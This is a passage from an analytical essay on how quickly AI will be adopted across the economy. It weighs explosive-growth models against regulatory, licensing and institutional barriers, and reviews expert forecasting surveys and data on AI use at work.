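In Narayanan's 2026 talk, the last stage on his path is now adaptation, in which people reorganise their work and institutions. He says this takes decades and has hardly begun even in software, where workers took up AI early. He counts regulation among the barriers because it often forbids productive uses of existing AI. He thinks many of these rules exist for good reasons, but that governments will have to change them. He expects all of the barriers to give way eventually: "it might take a couple of decades, but we will definitely get there." That is about half the time electrification took.

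The restated position also allows an exception. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a future discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In the same talk, he argues that self-improvement wouldn't transform the economy by itself, because the barriers are outside the laboratory. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also write that self-improvement can't remove external barriers, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. These caveats are candid, but they make the theory harder to test because they exclude the event most likely to refute it.

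They also doubt that governments could keep powerful AI scarce for long. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that the techniques are widely known and that rival states can match the leading models within months. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will change jobs slowly but thinks its dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions. They note that "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal with a laptop can skip the years a hospital needs to rebuild its work around AI, so serious harm could come before most of the benefits, when fewer people would miss the technology if a government restricted it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw that conclusion themselves, but it is roughly the order of events that the farm-animal essay and Klee describe.

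### Why artificial workers could speed up growth

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work people do. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30 per cent above its previous peak. That is about ten times the usual rate, and no large economy has ever grown that fast.

One of their models uses a standard equation for what an economy produces:

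Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is technology. If a country doubles its capital but has the same number of workers, its output rises by only 23 per cent, because there aren't enough people to run the new machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. Investors can build machines as fast as they can pay for them, but they can't add people that way, which keeps ordinary growth slow. An AI that can do a person's job turns L into something investors can also buy. More output then pays for more AI workers and more machines, which produce more output.

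How fast the economy would grow depends on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate of how much computing the human brain does and calculated that hardware with that capacity cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, their equation gives growth of 30 per cent a year if the world reinvests a fifth of its output, which is about what Western countries have historically saved. A higher estimate of the brain's computing raises the cost to $150,000 and lowers growth to about 6 per cent. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the higher cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. But these costs exclude robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000.

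AI workers could also do research, which would raise A and make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 is about as likely as not. In an earlier report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson concluded more cautiously that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain".

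The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) is a sceptical reply to both reports. It mainly objects that the models' results depend on exact parameter values. In the equation above, the exponents 0.7 and 0.3 add up to exactly 1, so doubling the inputs doubles the output, however large the economy gets. If the sum were a little lower, growth would eventually fade. The reply also cites evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, with American research productivity halving every 13 years.

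The knife edge matters less over a few decades than the criticism suggests. If the exponents added up to 0.95, growth that began at 30 per cent a year would still be about 24 per cent after inputs had grown a hundredfold. If they added up to 0.8, it would be about 12 per cent, which is not explosive but is faster than any rich country grows today. So the criticism is a good reason to doubt the 30 per cent figure, but a weaker one to doubt that growth would speed up a lot. Even the reply predicts a temporary speed-up that "could be quite dramatic".

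### Why regulation might not hold

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth, and regulation is among those they take most seriously. They think this objection became more plausible during the 2010s, when developers found that better AI takes enormous amounts of computing and data. A government can find a large data centre, so it could limit the largest training runs. It could also read copyright law so strictly that developers run short of data, or forbid AI to work in courts or hospitals without human supervision, which is the middle version of the forecast. Erdil and Besiroglu add that a large, visible failure might frighten people into accepting such rules.

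But they judge it "unlikely" that regulation would prevent explosive growth. One reason is that the potential gains are so large. Nuclear power offered somewhat cheaper or cleaner electricity, while AI that can replace most labour might multiply a country's output many times over and give it a military advantage. Another reason is that many governments would have to agree, and keep agreeing for decades. Reaching a given level of AI performance also takes less computing over time. For image recognition, the two estimates they cite have the computing needed halving every 9 or every 16 months. Over ten years that is a 180-fold to 10,000-fold reduction, so a legal limit on computing would have to get much stricter every year to have the same effect. They note that a human brain learns on very little energy and data, so in principle AI's requirements could fall very far.

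Their historical example is England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally, until the government gave up and repealed the bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology from foreigners who want it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a society can restrain its own use of a technology, because England was using the machines at home as fast as it could build them.

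They also argue that AI will be more like nuclear weapons than nuclear power, because states want it for their own strength and treaties will restrain them only imperfectly. The comparison helps their case less than they suppose, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after Hiroshima, a better record of restraint than anyone predicts for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay argues that AI would be different because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor, and AI has no equivalent. Advanced chips, the bottleneck Heninger pointed to, come closest.

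Narayanan and Kapoor accept that firms often race to cut corners on safety, as American steamboat operators and meatpackers did in the nineteenth century. They argue that these races end once a regulator makes firms pay for the harm they do. That remedy works within a country that has a regulator, but not between countries, which have no common one, and their original essay explicitly leaves out military AI. Rivalry between states is probably the strongest pressure to adopt, so this is a large gap in the argument that adoption will be slow.

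### A tenth of the world says yes

A simple calculation shows how much a holdout might matter. This is an illustration and not a forecast. Suppose countries with a tenth of the world economy let AI do any work it can, and grow by 30 per cent a year. The other nine-tenths forbid it and grow by 3 per cent. The permitting countries overtake the rest after t years, when

0.1 × 1.30^t = 0.9 × 1.03^t

This gives t = ln 9 / ln(1.30/1.03), or about 9.4 years. If the permitting countries grew by 10 per cent a year instead, it would take about 33 years. The table adds a slower case, and a second column for permitting countries that start with a quarter of the world economy, roughly America's share.

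| Growth where AI is permitted (3% elsewhere) | Years to overtake, starting from a tenth | Years to overtake, starting from a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| 10% a year | 33 | 17 |
| 5% a year | 114 | 57 |

The pressure to adopt AI depends almost entirely on the growth rate, which people disagree about. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2 per cent a year to 2.5, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). If the countries that permit AI made up a tenth of the world economy and grew at 2.5 per cent while the rest grew at 2, they would need about 450 years to overtake the rest. No government would change its hospital rules because of such a slow shift. Growth of 10 per cent a year has a precedent in China, which kept up roughly that rate for a long time. But China was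 catching up with richer countries and could copy what they had already worked out.

The calculation also leaves out trade between the two groups. The cautious countries could buy cheap goods that AI had designed and made elsewhere, which would raise their own growth and reduce the pressure on them to change. They might also buy AI services over the internet, so that people there used AI despite the ban. Or they could refuse to trade, which would hurt the permitting countries too. After growing by 30 per cent a year for 9.4 years, the permitting countries would be producing about twelve times as much as at the start, and a small group of countries would struggle to find the energy, metals and customers for that on their own.

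Relations between countries could slow adoption or speed it up. A small country that wants to permit every use of AI may be held back because it depends on a cautious neighbour for defence, or on American or Dutch companies for chips and the machines that make them. If a large country permits every use, its rivals may follow out of fear, whether or not their voters approve.

Countries that restrict AI would probably copy those that permit it well before being overtaken. After three years of growth at 30 per cent a year, the permitting countries would have more than doubled their output while the others had grown by a total of 9 per cent, and every finance minister would know it. Still, governments don't always copy a neighbour's success. Germany closed its nuclear plants after decades next door to France's. Germany had far less to gain from copying France than countries would have here, so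 the example only shows that imitation isn't automatic. The permitting countries could also adopt the others' restrictions if they had a disaster.

Even if the permissive countries overtook the others, that wouldn't by itself change the rules elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu ask whether regulation can hold down world growth, and a few permissive countries might be enough to prevent that. But the forecast is about what AI is allowed to do in people's lives, and most people might still live where only a doctor can prescribe. They would be poorer than they could be, as Italians have paid more for electricity than they might have, and they might put up with it for quite a long time.

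### If people keep some of the work

Another of Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations suggests that explosive growth is compatible with the middle version, in which people sign off on the most important decisions. It assumes that AI does some tasks in practically unlimited amounts and that people move into the tasks that remain. The result depends on how many tasks remain and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

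If people keep a tenth of the tasks, and substitution is about as easy as it is between capital and labour in the American economy, output rises a hundredfold, or 30 per cent a year if spread over 17 years. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and substitution is harder than most estimates suggest, the same formula gives an eightfold rise. Spread over 40 years, that is a little over 5 per cent a year, which would be remarkable but not explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the second set of assumptions unfavourable, though they accept that people keeping a quarter of the tasks becomes more believable if AI keeps making up facts and people have to check its work.

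Institutions that reserve some decisions for people could therefore slow growth a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much they reserve. The calculation also probably makes the middle version look better for the economy than it would be. It assumes that people can move freely into whatever work is left, but that work would require a licence, and a copywriter who lost their job couldn't start prescribing drugs. If only a fixed number of doctors, judges and engineers could do the remaining tasks, waiting times would grow and hold back the rest of the economy.

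Narayanan has a different view of which work will stay human. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes an interview in which he expects AI to take over "any task in the economy that you can specify precisely enough". People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, such as deciding what to do next, because nobody knows what might go wrong. On this view, some human bottlenecks would remain even without licensing laws. But much licensed work, which is often easy to specify, would be open to AI as soon as the law allowed.

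### Whether AI can clear its own obstacles

The most serious challenge to the electricity comparison is that AI might help with the work of redesigning a factory, which electric motors never did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI could begin as slowly as electricity did and then behave quite differently.

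The scenario *AI 2027*, which a group including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the writer Scott Alexander published in April 2025, takes this much further. *Lab vs. Life* explains that in this scenario, AI far more capable than any person develops in relative isolation inside a research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to come from a long back-and-forth between laboratories and everyday use, with developers learning things from each product that they couldn't have learned in the laboratory. If they are right, slow adoption also delays the development of the AI that is supposed to speed up adoption.

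AI could help overcome some of the obstacles to its own adoption, and the need for tacit knowledge looks like the easiest. A capable agent could read ten years of a company's email, sit in on its meetings and question its staff, much as a new employee does, and then share what it had learned with a thousand copies of itself. Connecting AI to old software mostly means writing more software, which AI could help with. Organisational habits are harder to change, but a new firm doesn't have any. If a new accounting company built around AI agents does the same work for a tenth of the price, older firms will adapt or close. This is a reason to think that AI adoption will take less than 40 years in much of office work.

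More capable AI would do little to remove other obstacles. A five-year drug trial would still take five years, though a better drug might need fewer trials. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that many barriers to adoption are more structural than people assume, and that better capabilities won't remove them. The clearest example is regulatory approval, which is still required however good the application is. People also can't legally get around a licensing law by starting a new firm.

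The claim that AI can remove its own obstacles therefore counts much more against the weak version than against the middle one. More reliable AI partly weakens the middle version by removing the best argument for keeping a human signature, but it doesn't affect signatures that are kept for other reasons.

### Losers with a veto

Erdil and Besiroglu treat the enormous total gain in income from AI as an incentive for governments to permit it. But governments don't decide on total gains alone, and the people who would lose from a change may be better organised than those who would gain.

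Suppose that letting AI provide a licensed service would save 300 million people $50 each a year and cost 100,000 licence-holders $50,000 each. The public gains $15 billion and the licence-holders lose $5 billion. Hardly anyone will go to a public meeting over $50, but all of the licence-holders will go and bring lawyers. The winners could pay the losers twice what they lost and still come out ahead, but the losers would have to trust future governments to keep paying, and they may prefer to keep the licence. This is the political side of Andreessen's complaint that so many American jobs are licensed, unionised or in the civil service.

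Unlike in the usual example, some of the winners from AI are also few, rich and organised. AI companies can afford as many lawyers as any profession can. If the gains were anywhere near as large as Erdil and Besiroglu think possible, each person would save thousands of dollars, and people do vote over sums that large. Losers would find it harder to block a doubling of everyone's income for decades than to block a modest improvement for that long.

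The Foundation for American Innovation's reply adds that our current institutions couldn't sustain growth of 30 per cent a year. It argues that anyone who expects AI to break through every regulatory bottleneck is in effect predicting "massive property rights violations" and a change of regime. A factory that doubles in size every two or three years needs land that belongs to someone, and permits that usually take five years to issue. The reply treats this as a reason to doubt explosive growth, but it could equally mean that growth would come first to countries where the government can override its citizens' objections, and China's reactors are some evidence for that.

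Institutions can also fail to adopt something that hardly anyone opposes. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In their May 2026 essay, they blame the American government's weakness on decades of accumulating "veto points", stages at which someone can stop a decision.

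Veto points protect existing law. Licensing laws already cover medicine and legal practice, so opponents of AI in those fields only need to block a repeal. Chatbots and coding agents are already legal, so their opponents have to get a new law through every stage at which an AI company can stop it. A government that struggles to pass laws is therefore likely to leave AI unable to prescribe drugs but available on everyone's phone. The main exception is a decision that one person can make alone. A president can restrict a technology by executive order in a day, without waiting for Congress, and the next president can lift the restriction just as fast.

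## What surveyed experts and forecasters expect

The arguments so far come mostly from people who have taken a side. Researchers have also surveyed hundreds of experts and experienced forecasters about AI. Hardly any of the survey questions are directly about whether institutions will confine AI, but several are close enough to be useful.

### The panel and its forecasts of use

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the first continuous panel of AI experts, in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting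 tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public.

On many questions, each panelist gives a median, the figure they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. They also give a low figure and a high one, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below the low figure and a 25% chance that it falls above the high one. They write down their reasons too. Experts earn about $2,000 a year for taking part and can win prizes for accuracy, so they have some incentive to be honest.

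People linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many worry about catastrophic risks from AI, made up 28 per cent of the experts who answered but 14 per cent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these people's answers less weight to correct for this, the results barely changed. Profession made little difference either. Economists, who have a reputation for doubting AI, gave much the same forecasts as people in the industry, who have the opposite reputation.

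In 2025 the experts predicted fast growth from low levels:

| What panelists forecast | Starting level | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | about 4% (2024) | 18% | 9–30% | 10% |
| American ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% | 10–40% | 12% |
| American adults using AI for companionship every day, 2040 | 6% (2025) | 30% | 16–40% | 20% |

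The figure for work hours is weak evidence of AI's authority, because any help from AI counts. It is also an imprecise measure of use. One panelist wondered whether a brief that used to take five hours, and now takes thirty minutes with AI, should count as five hours of assisted work or half an hour. If AI did the whole job, the statistic would not include those hours at all.

The forecast also started from a shaky estimate. Panelists saw a figure suggesting that AI assisted 2 per cent of work hours in September 2024, and the median expert predicted 4 per cent for 2025. A later revision of the estimate gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1 per cent for November 2024. By that measure, AI use had already reached the level predicted for 2025 before the experts made their forecasts. An expert whose forecast of 18 per cent reflected an expected ninefold rise from 2 per cent would presumably have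 said about 37 per cent if shown the later figure.

Driverless cars matter more for the middle version of the forecast because they act alone in a high-consequence task. Superforecasters predicted that they would provide 8 per cent of ride-hailing trips by 2030, while experts predicted 20 per cent. Optimists pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling every year. Sceptics mostly cited snow, cost and the work of adapting cars to each city, but some expected a "patchwork of rules" across the states or opposition from unions. One wrote that "ride share drivers aren't going to go down without a fight". Ride-hailing is a small part of all driving, so even if the experts are right, AI would drive far less than a few per cent of all miles.

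Panelists also thought regulators could delay AI's results without restricting AI itself. The median expert predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for 25 per cent of sales of newly approved American drugs by 2040. Some who gave lower figures noted that approval typically takes more than ten years, however a drug is discovered. AI companions don't need such approval, and many panelists who expected their use to spread thought regulation was unlikely. Others expected new limits after several suicides that AI companions may have contributed to.

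### What the panel thinks will slow AI down

The third survey came closest to testing the forecast. Panelists had listed what they thought was holding AI back, and the researchers grouped their answers into nine barriers. Each expert then predicted what percentage of the expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that a given barrier had significantly slowed adoption.

The experts' median answer was 40 per cent for unreliability and for the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations, and 30 to 35 per cent for restrictive regulation, cultural resistance and poor data. The median was 20 to 25 per cent for cost, lack of skills, lack of uses and a backlash over harm to minds and the environment. This ranking is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption than to Klee's of a clampdown, but the margins are small. For regulation, the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from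 20 to 60 per cent.

These figures are easy to mistake for probabilities, as the institute did with another question. The experts had predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would pick the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 as the best description of events, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of that scenario. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, a reader compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean a 55 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected the wording.

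The answers about barriers set an upper limit on the probabilities because they are medians. An expert who answers 35 for regulation thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that 35 per cent of the panel or fewer will blame regulation. That expert must therefore think the chance of a majority blaming it is at most 50 per cent, and may think it is close to zero.

The wording creates another difficulty, because a barrier counts only if it slowed adoption "relative to popular expectations" in 2025. If most states still forbid AI to prescribe in 2030, as nearly everyone expected, a careful panelist would have to answer that the law hadn't slowed adoption relative to expectations, even though it had done exactly what the middle version predicts. The question also treats all uses of AI together. If chatbots were widely used but no AI could sign a prescription, regulation would hardly have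 slowed adoption as a whole.

In their written reasons, panelists who expected little trouble from regulation mostly cited competition between the United States and China, which they thought would lead both governments to leave their companies alone. One thought politicians knew too little about technology to act in time. Others expected regulation to hold back Europe but not the United States, or thought companies would struggle with rules that differ between countries and industries.

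The respondents were just as divided about the effect of public opinion. One wrote that "soft social factors do very little" when the economic case is good, while another expected cultural resistance to grow very large once people started losing jobs. A third couldn't think of any technology that a social backlash had hindered, though nuclear power in Germany and Italy is an example.

### Restrictions and disasters

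The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, included a question about whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 25 per cent by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. Superforecasters also put it at 50 per cent by 2030.

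Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers that European regulators were due to gain in August 2026. Others thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, or that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

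The experts gave a 50 per cent chance that a government would use its power to restrict AI at least once. A three-month delay to one model would count just as much as a ten-year ban on all new models, so the forecast doesn't imply a 50 per cent chance that AI will be kept out of everyday use. Even people who think AI will soon be everywhere could accept the forecast.

The panel also estimated the chance of an event similar to the warning shot in Klee's forecast and the farm-animal essay. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to be the cause, followed by military systems. Transport accidents, which the farm-animal essay uses as examples, ranked lower.

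The experts thought that such an event, if it ever happens, has a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2035 and a 25 per cent chance by 2031. Multiplying these figures by 62 per cent gives roughly 31 per cent by 2035 and 15 per cent by 2031. The panel therefore considers a restriction on a release much more likely than a disaster in the next few years. Klee and the farm-animal essay predict that restrictions will follow a disaster, but governments may impose them before one happens.

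Some panelists shared Klee's view of how people would react. They doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first. But the forecasts don't cover how long such rules would last, and two years of restrictions after a disaster would not confine AI for decades.

### How important AI will be, and when AGI will arrive

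The experts do not, on the whole, expect AI to end up in a minor role. In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, they used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their average forecasts for 2040:

- 35 per cent that AI will be a "technology of the century", like electricity
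- 24 per cent that it will be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture
- 11 per cent that it will reach the top level, alongside the rise of humans

That leaves about 30 per cent for outcomes in which AI matters less. Some of that must cover AI that disappoints, so the average expert's probability that institutions will hold capable AI to a minor role by 2040 should be well below 30 per cent. The middle version could still come true, because an AI that advised every doctor and lawyer might matter as much as electricity without acting alone. Experts and superforecasters had both slightly raised their estimates of AI's importance in the nine months since the first survey.

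The same panelists forecast when AGI would arrive, defined as a commercially available system that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of a person. The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

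The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057, if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Release restrictions could push the date back further without slowing research, because a system counts only if it is commercially available, and one that its developer kept private wouldn't be. Licensing laws wouldn't affect the date, because an AI that any hospital could buy would count even if no state let it practise medicine.

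### The 69-year gap

Another survey seems to offer much stronger evidence for the forecast. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It was the most recent large survey of experts as of early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. The respondents' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

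Grace and colleagues told people answering either question to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An occupation counted as automatable once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, even if they weren't allowed to. The 69 years between the two answers are therefore not an estimate of how long laws, unions and custom will hold the machines back, although Sarma and colleagues encourage that reading when they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

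Taken literally, the two dates should be almost the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to name an occupation that is still out of reach. Grace and colleagues didn't know what explained the gap, but they noted two differences in the questions. People answering about labour first considered particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought practical difficulties to mind. And only those answering about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those answering about labour could allow for a war or for social constraints such as a ban on AI research.

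Other comparisons suggest that wording strongly affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues note that asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the answers by 10 to 15 years. In the previous survey, in 2022, the two dates were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69 in about a year. Laws and public attitudes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the 35-year drop. LEAP's experts used a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, which makes it an easier milestone, yet they gave a date later than 2047. They were different people answering at a different time, but one would expect the easier milestone to come first.

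If the researchers followed the instructions, none of the 69-year gap reflects expected social constraints. Some probably considered adoption anyway, but there is no way to tell how many years this added. The gap is therefore very weak evidence that AI researchers expect society to resist AI.

### What experts disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but American economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Official and private forecasters typically predict about 2 per cent over the medium term.

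When asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing humans at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected growth of around 4 per cent a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

Most of the disagreement about growth in the survey was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. To see how each kind of disagreement affects a forecast, suppose an economist sees a 20 per cent chance of rapid AI progress, and expects growth of 4 per cent with it and 2 per cent without. Her overall forecast is 2.4 per cent. A colleague who doubles the chance of rapid progress gets 2.8 per cent. Another who keeps the chance at 20 per cent but expects rapid progress to bring growth of 10 per cent gets 3.6 per cent.

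This supports treating what AI can do and what it will change as separate questions, but it doesn't show that institutions explain the difference. An economist who expects little growth from highly capable AI may have licensing laws in mind, or just as easily slow companies, scarce energy or a lack of things people want to buy.

The growth forecasts also weaken the argument that competition will force every country to adopt AI. Suppose countries with a tenth of the world economy permit AI and grow by 4 per cent a year, while the rest restrict it and grow by 2. The permitting countries would need about 113 years to overtake the others, compared with under ten if AI brought growth of 30 per cent. After ten years they would still be about a fifth richer than if they had grown at 2 per cent, and voters elsewhere might well notice. This reasoning is partly circular, though, since experts may predict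 only 4 per cent growth because they expect institutions to hold back AI's use.

LEAP's tenth survey, in June and July 2026, produced similar numbers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich countries to grow by 5 per cent in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 per cent. The experts also thought rapid progress would cut deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to 500,000 in 2050, compared with 1.65 million if progress was slow. Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would help much in the near term, citing weak health systems and poverty, which would slow AI down in poor countries even if every government welcomed it.

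One result from the tenth survey is evidence against a clampdown. The experts estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress was rapid. A government that took popular systems away would therefore deprive voters of something they valued highly. However, a minority of heavy users raises the average, and most people might give up their chatbot for much less.

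### How far to trust the forecasts

Few forecasts about AI have come due, so it is hard to know whose to trust. The best record so far comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, on AI and other risks, that had resolved by mid-2025. Murphy and colleagues found that the two groups were about equally accurate and that both had significantly underestimated AI progress. People's accuracy on these questions had no correlation with their beliefs about the long term, so a good recent record doesn't settle whose forecast to trust about what AI will be allowed to do in 2045.

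LEAP's experts may also be underestimating progress. In the eighth survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One fast result doesn't discredit the panel or show that its forecasts of adoption are too slow. If AI keeps improving faster than expected while hospitals and courts change at their usual speed, the gap between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do will grow.

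Governments sometimes use scenarios instead of forecasts. Scenarios carry no probabilities, so they can't be inaccurate in the same way. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science described five scenarios for 2030. In one, companies deploy AI widely, it disrupts employment and the public turns against it. In another, AI disappoints and many businesses struggle to use it well. In none of the five do institutions keep highly capable AI out of use. But the scenarios look only seven years ahead, so this omission is weak evidence against a forecast about decades.

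### A question that would test the forecast

To test the middle version, a survey would have to hold AI's ability fixed. Otherwise a low answer might only mean that the panelist expects AI to be bad at the job. The question also needs a specific act, place and date, for example:

> Suppose that by the end of 2035, large independent trials show that an AI system makes serious prescribing errors no more often than the average family doctor. In 2045, what percentage of new prescriptions in the United States will AI issue without a human approving each one before the patient can get the drug?

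Panelists would answer twice, once as things stand and once assuming that no law requires human approval from 2036. If their median rose from 4 per cent to 30, the 26-point difference would be the effect they expected from the law. Liability, habit, cost and patients' preference for a human doctor would have to explain why the second figure wasn't higher. The same two questions could be asked about miles driven or contracts signed. Asking them about China and Germany would show whether panelists expect resistance to AI to vary by country, as resistance to nuclear power did.

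The clampdown in the farm-animal essay needs a different question, in which duration matters:

> Before 2045, will the United States or the European Union keep a general-purpose AI system that once had at least 100 million users off the market for five years in a row, because of harm it did or might do?

Nobody will be able to check these answers for a long time, so the panel should also forecast something that resolves soon. For example, it could forecast how many American states will, at the end of 2028, let an AI issue a first-time prescription without a human approving it first. Utah's acne pilot reaches that stage after its first 100 patients. Forecasters who expect other states to follow quickly and those who expect Utah to reverse course could learn who was closer within about two years.

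## How much AI is used at work, and what holds it back

The experts' forecast for 2030 started from an estimate that generative AI assisted about 4 per cent of American work hours in 2024. People use AI at work much more now, but estimates of the increase vary with who is surveyed and what counts as use.

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in the latest results 25 per cent had, and 28 per cent expected to be using it within six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the figure was 17 to 20 per cent, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026). Use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. If firms kept running into obstacles they hadn't foreseen,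 use would probably have fallen short of their predictions.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". That wording would miss a sales team that drafts its emails with a chatbot. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a study which found that fewer than 6 per cent of American firms used any of five AI technologies in 2018.

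The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead. This table compares its latest results, from *Artificial Intelligence*, with earlier ones from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| American employees who use AI at work | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 40% | 45% | 50% | 53% |
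| At least a few times a week | 19% | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| Daily | 8% | 10% | 13% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI only occasionally has stayed at 21 or 22 per cent. All of the net growth has been in frequent use, and daily use has doubled. If daily use keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of American employees will use AI every day by 2032.

Even people who use AI daily may use it for only a small part of their work. Suppose that, among 100 full-time employees who match Gallup's latest figures, the 16 daily users spend an hour a day with AI, the 16 next most frequent users spend an hour and a half a week, and the rest spend almost no time on it. Together they use AI for 104 of their 4,000 weekly hours, or 2.6 per cent, even though 53 per cent of them use it and 16 per cent use it daily. The hour a day is a guess, but Bick, Blandin and Deming found the same pattern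 in data from 2024, when about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

The time saved by AI is concentrated among a minority of workers too. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer. Fifty-five per cent of workers used AI for work less than once a month. A third said it saved them at least an hour a week, and the 9 per cent who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the time saved. If everyone in these groups saved only the minimum, the average across all workers would still be nearly an hour a week, or about 2.4 per cent of a 40-hour week. People may misjudge how much time they save, though.

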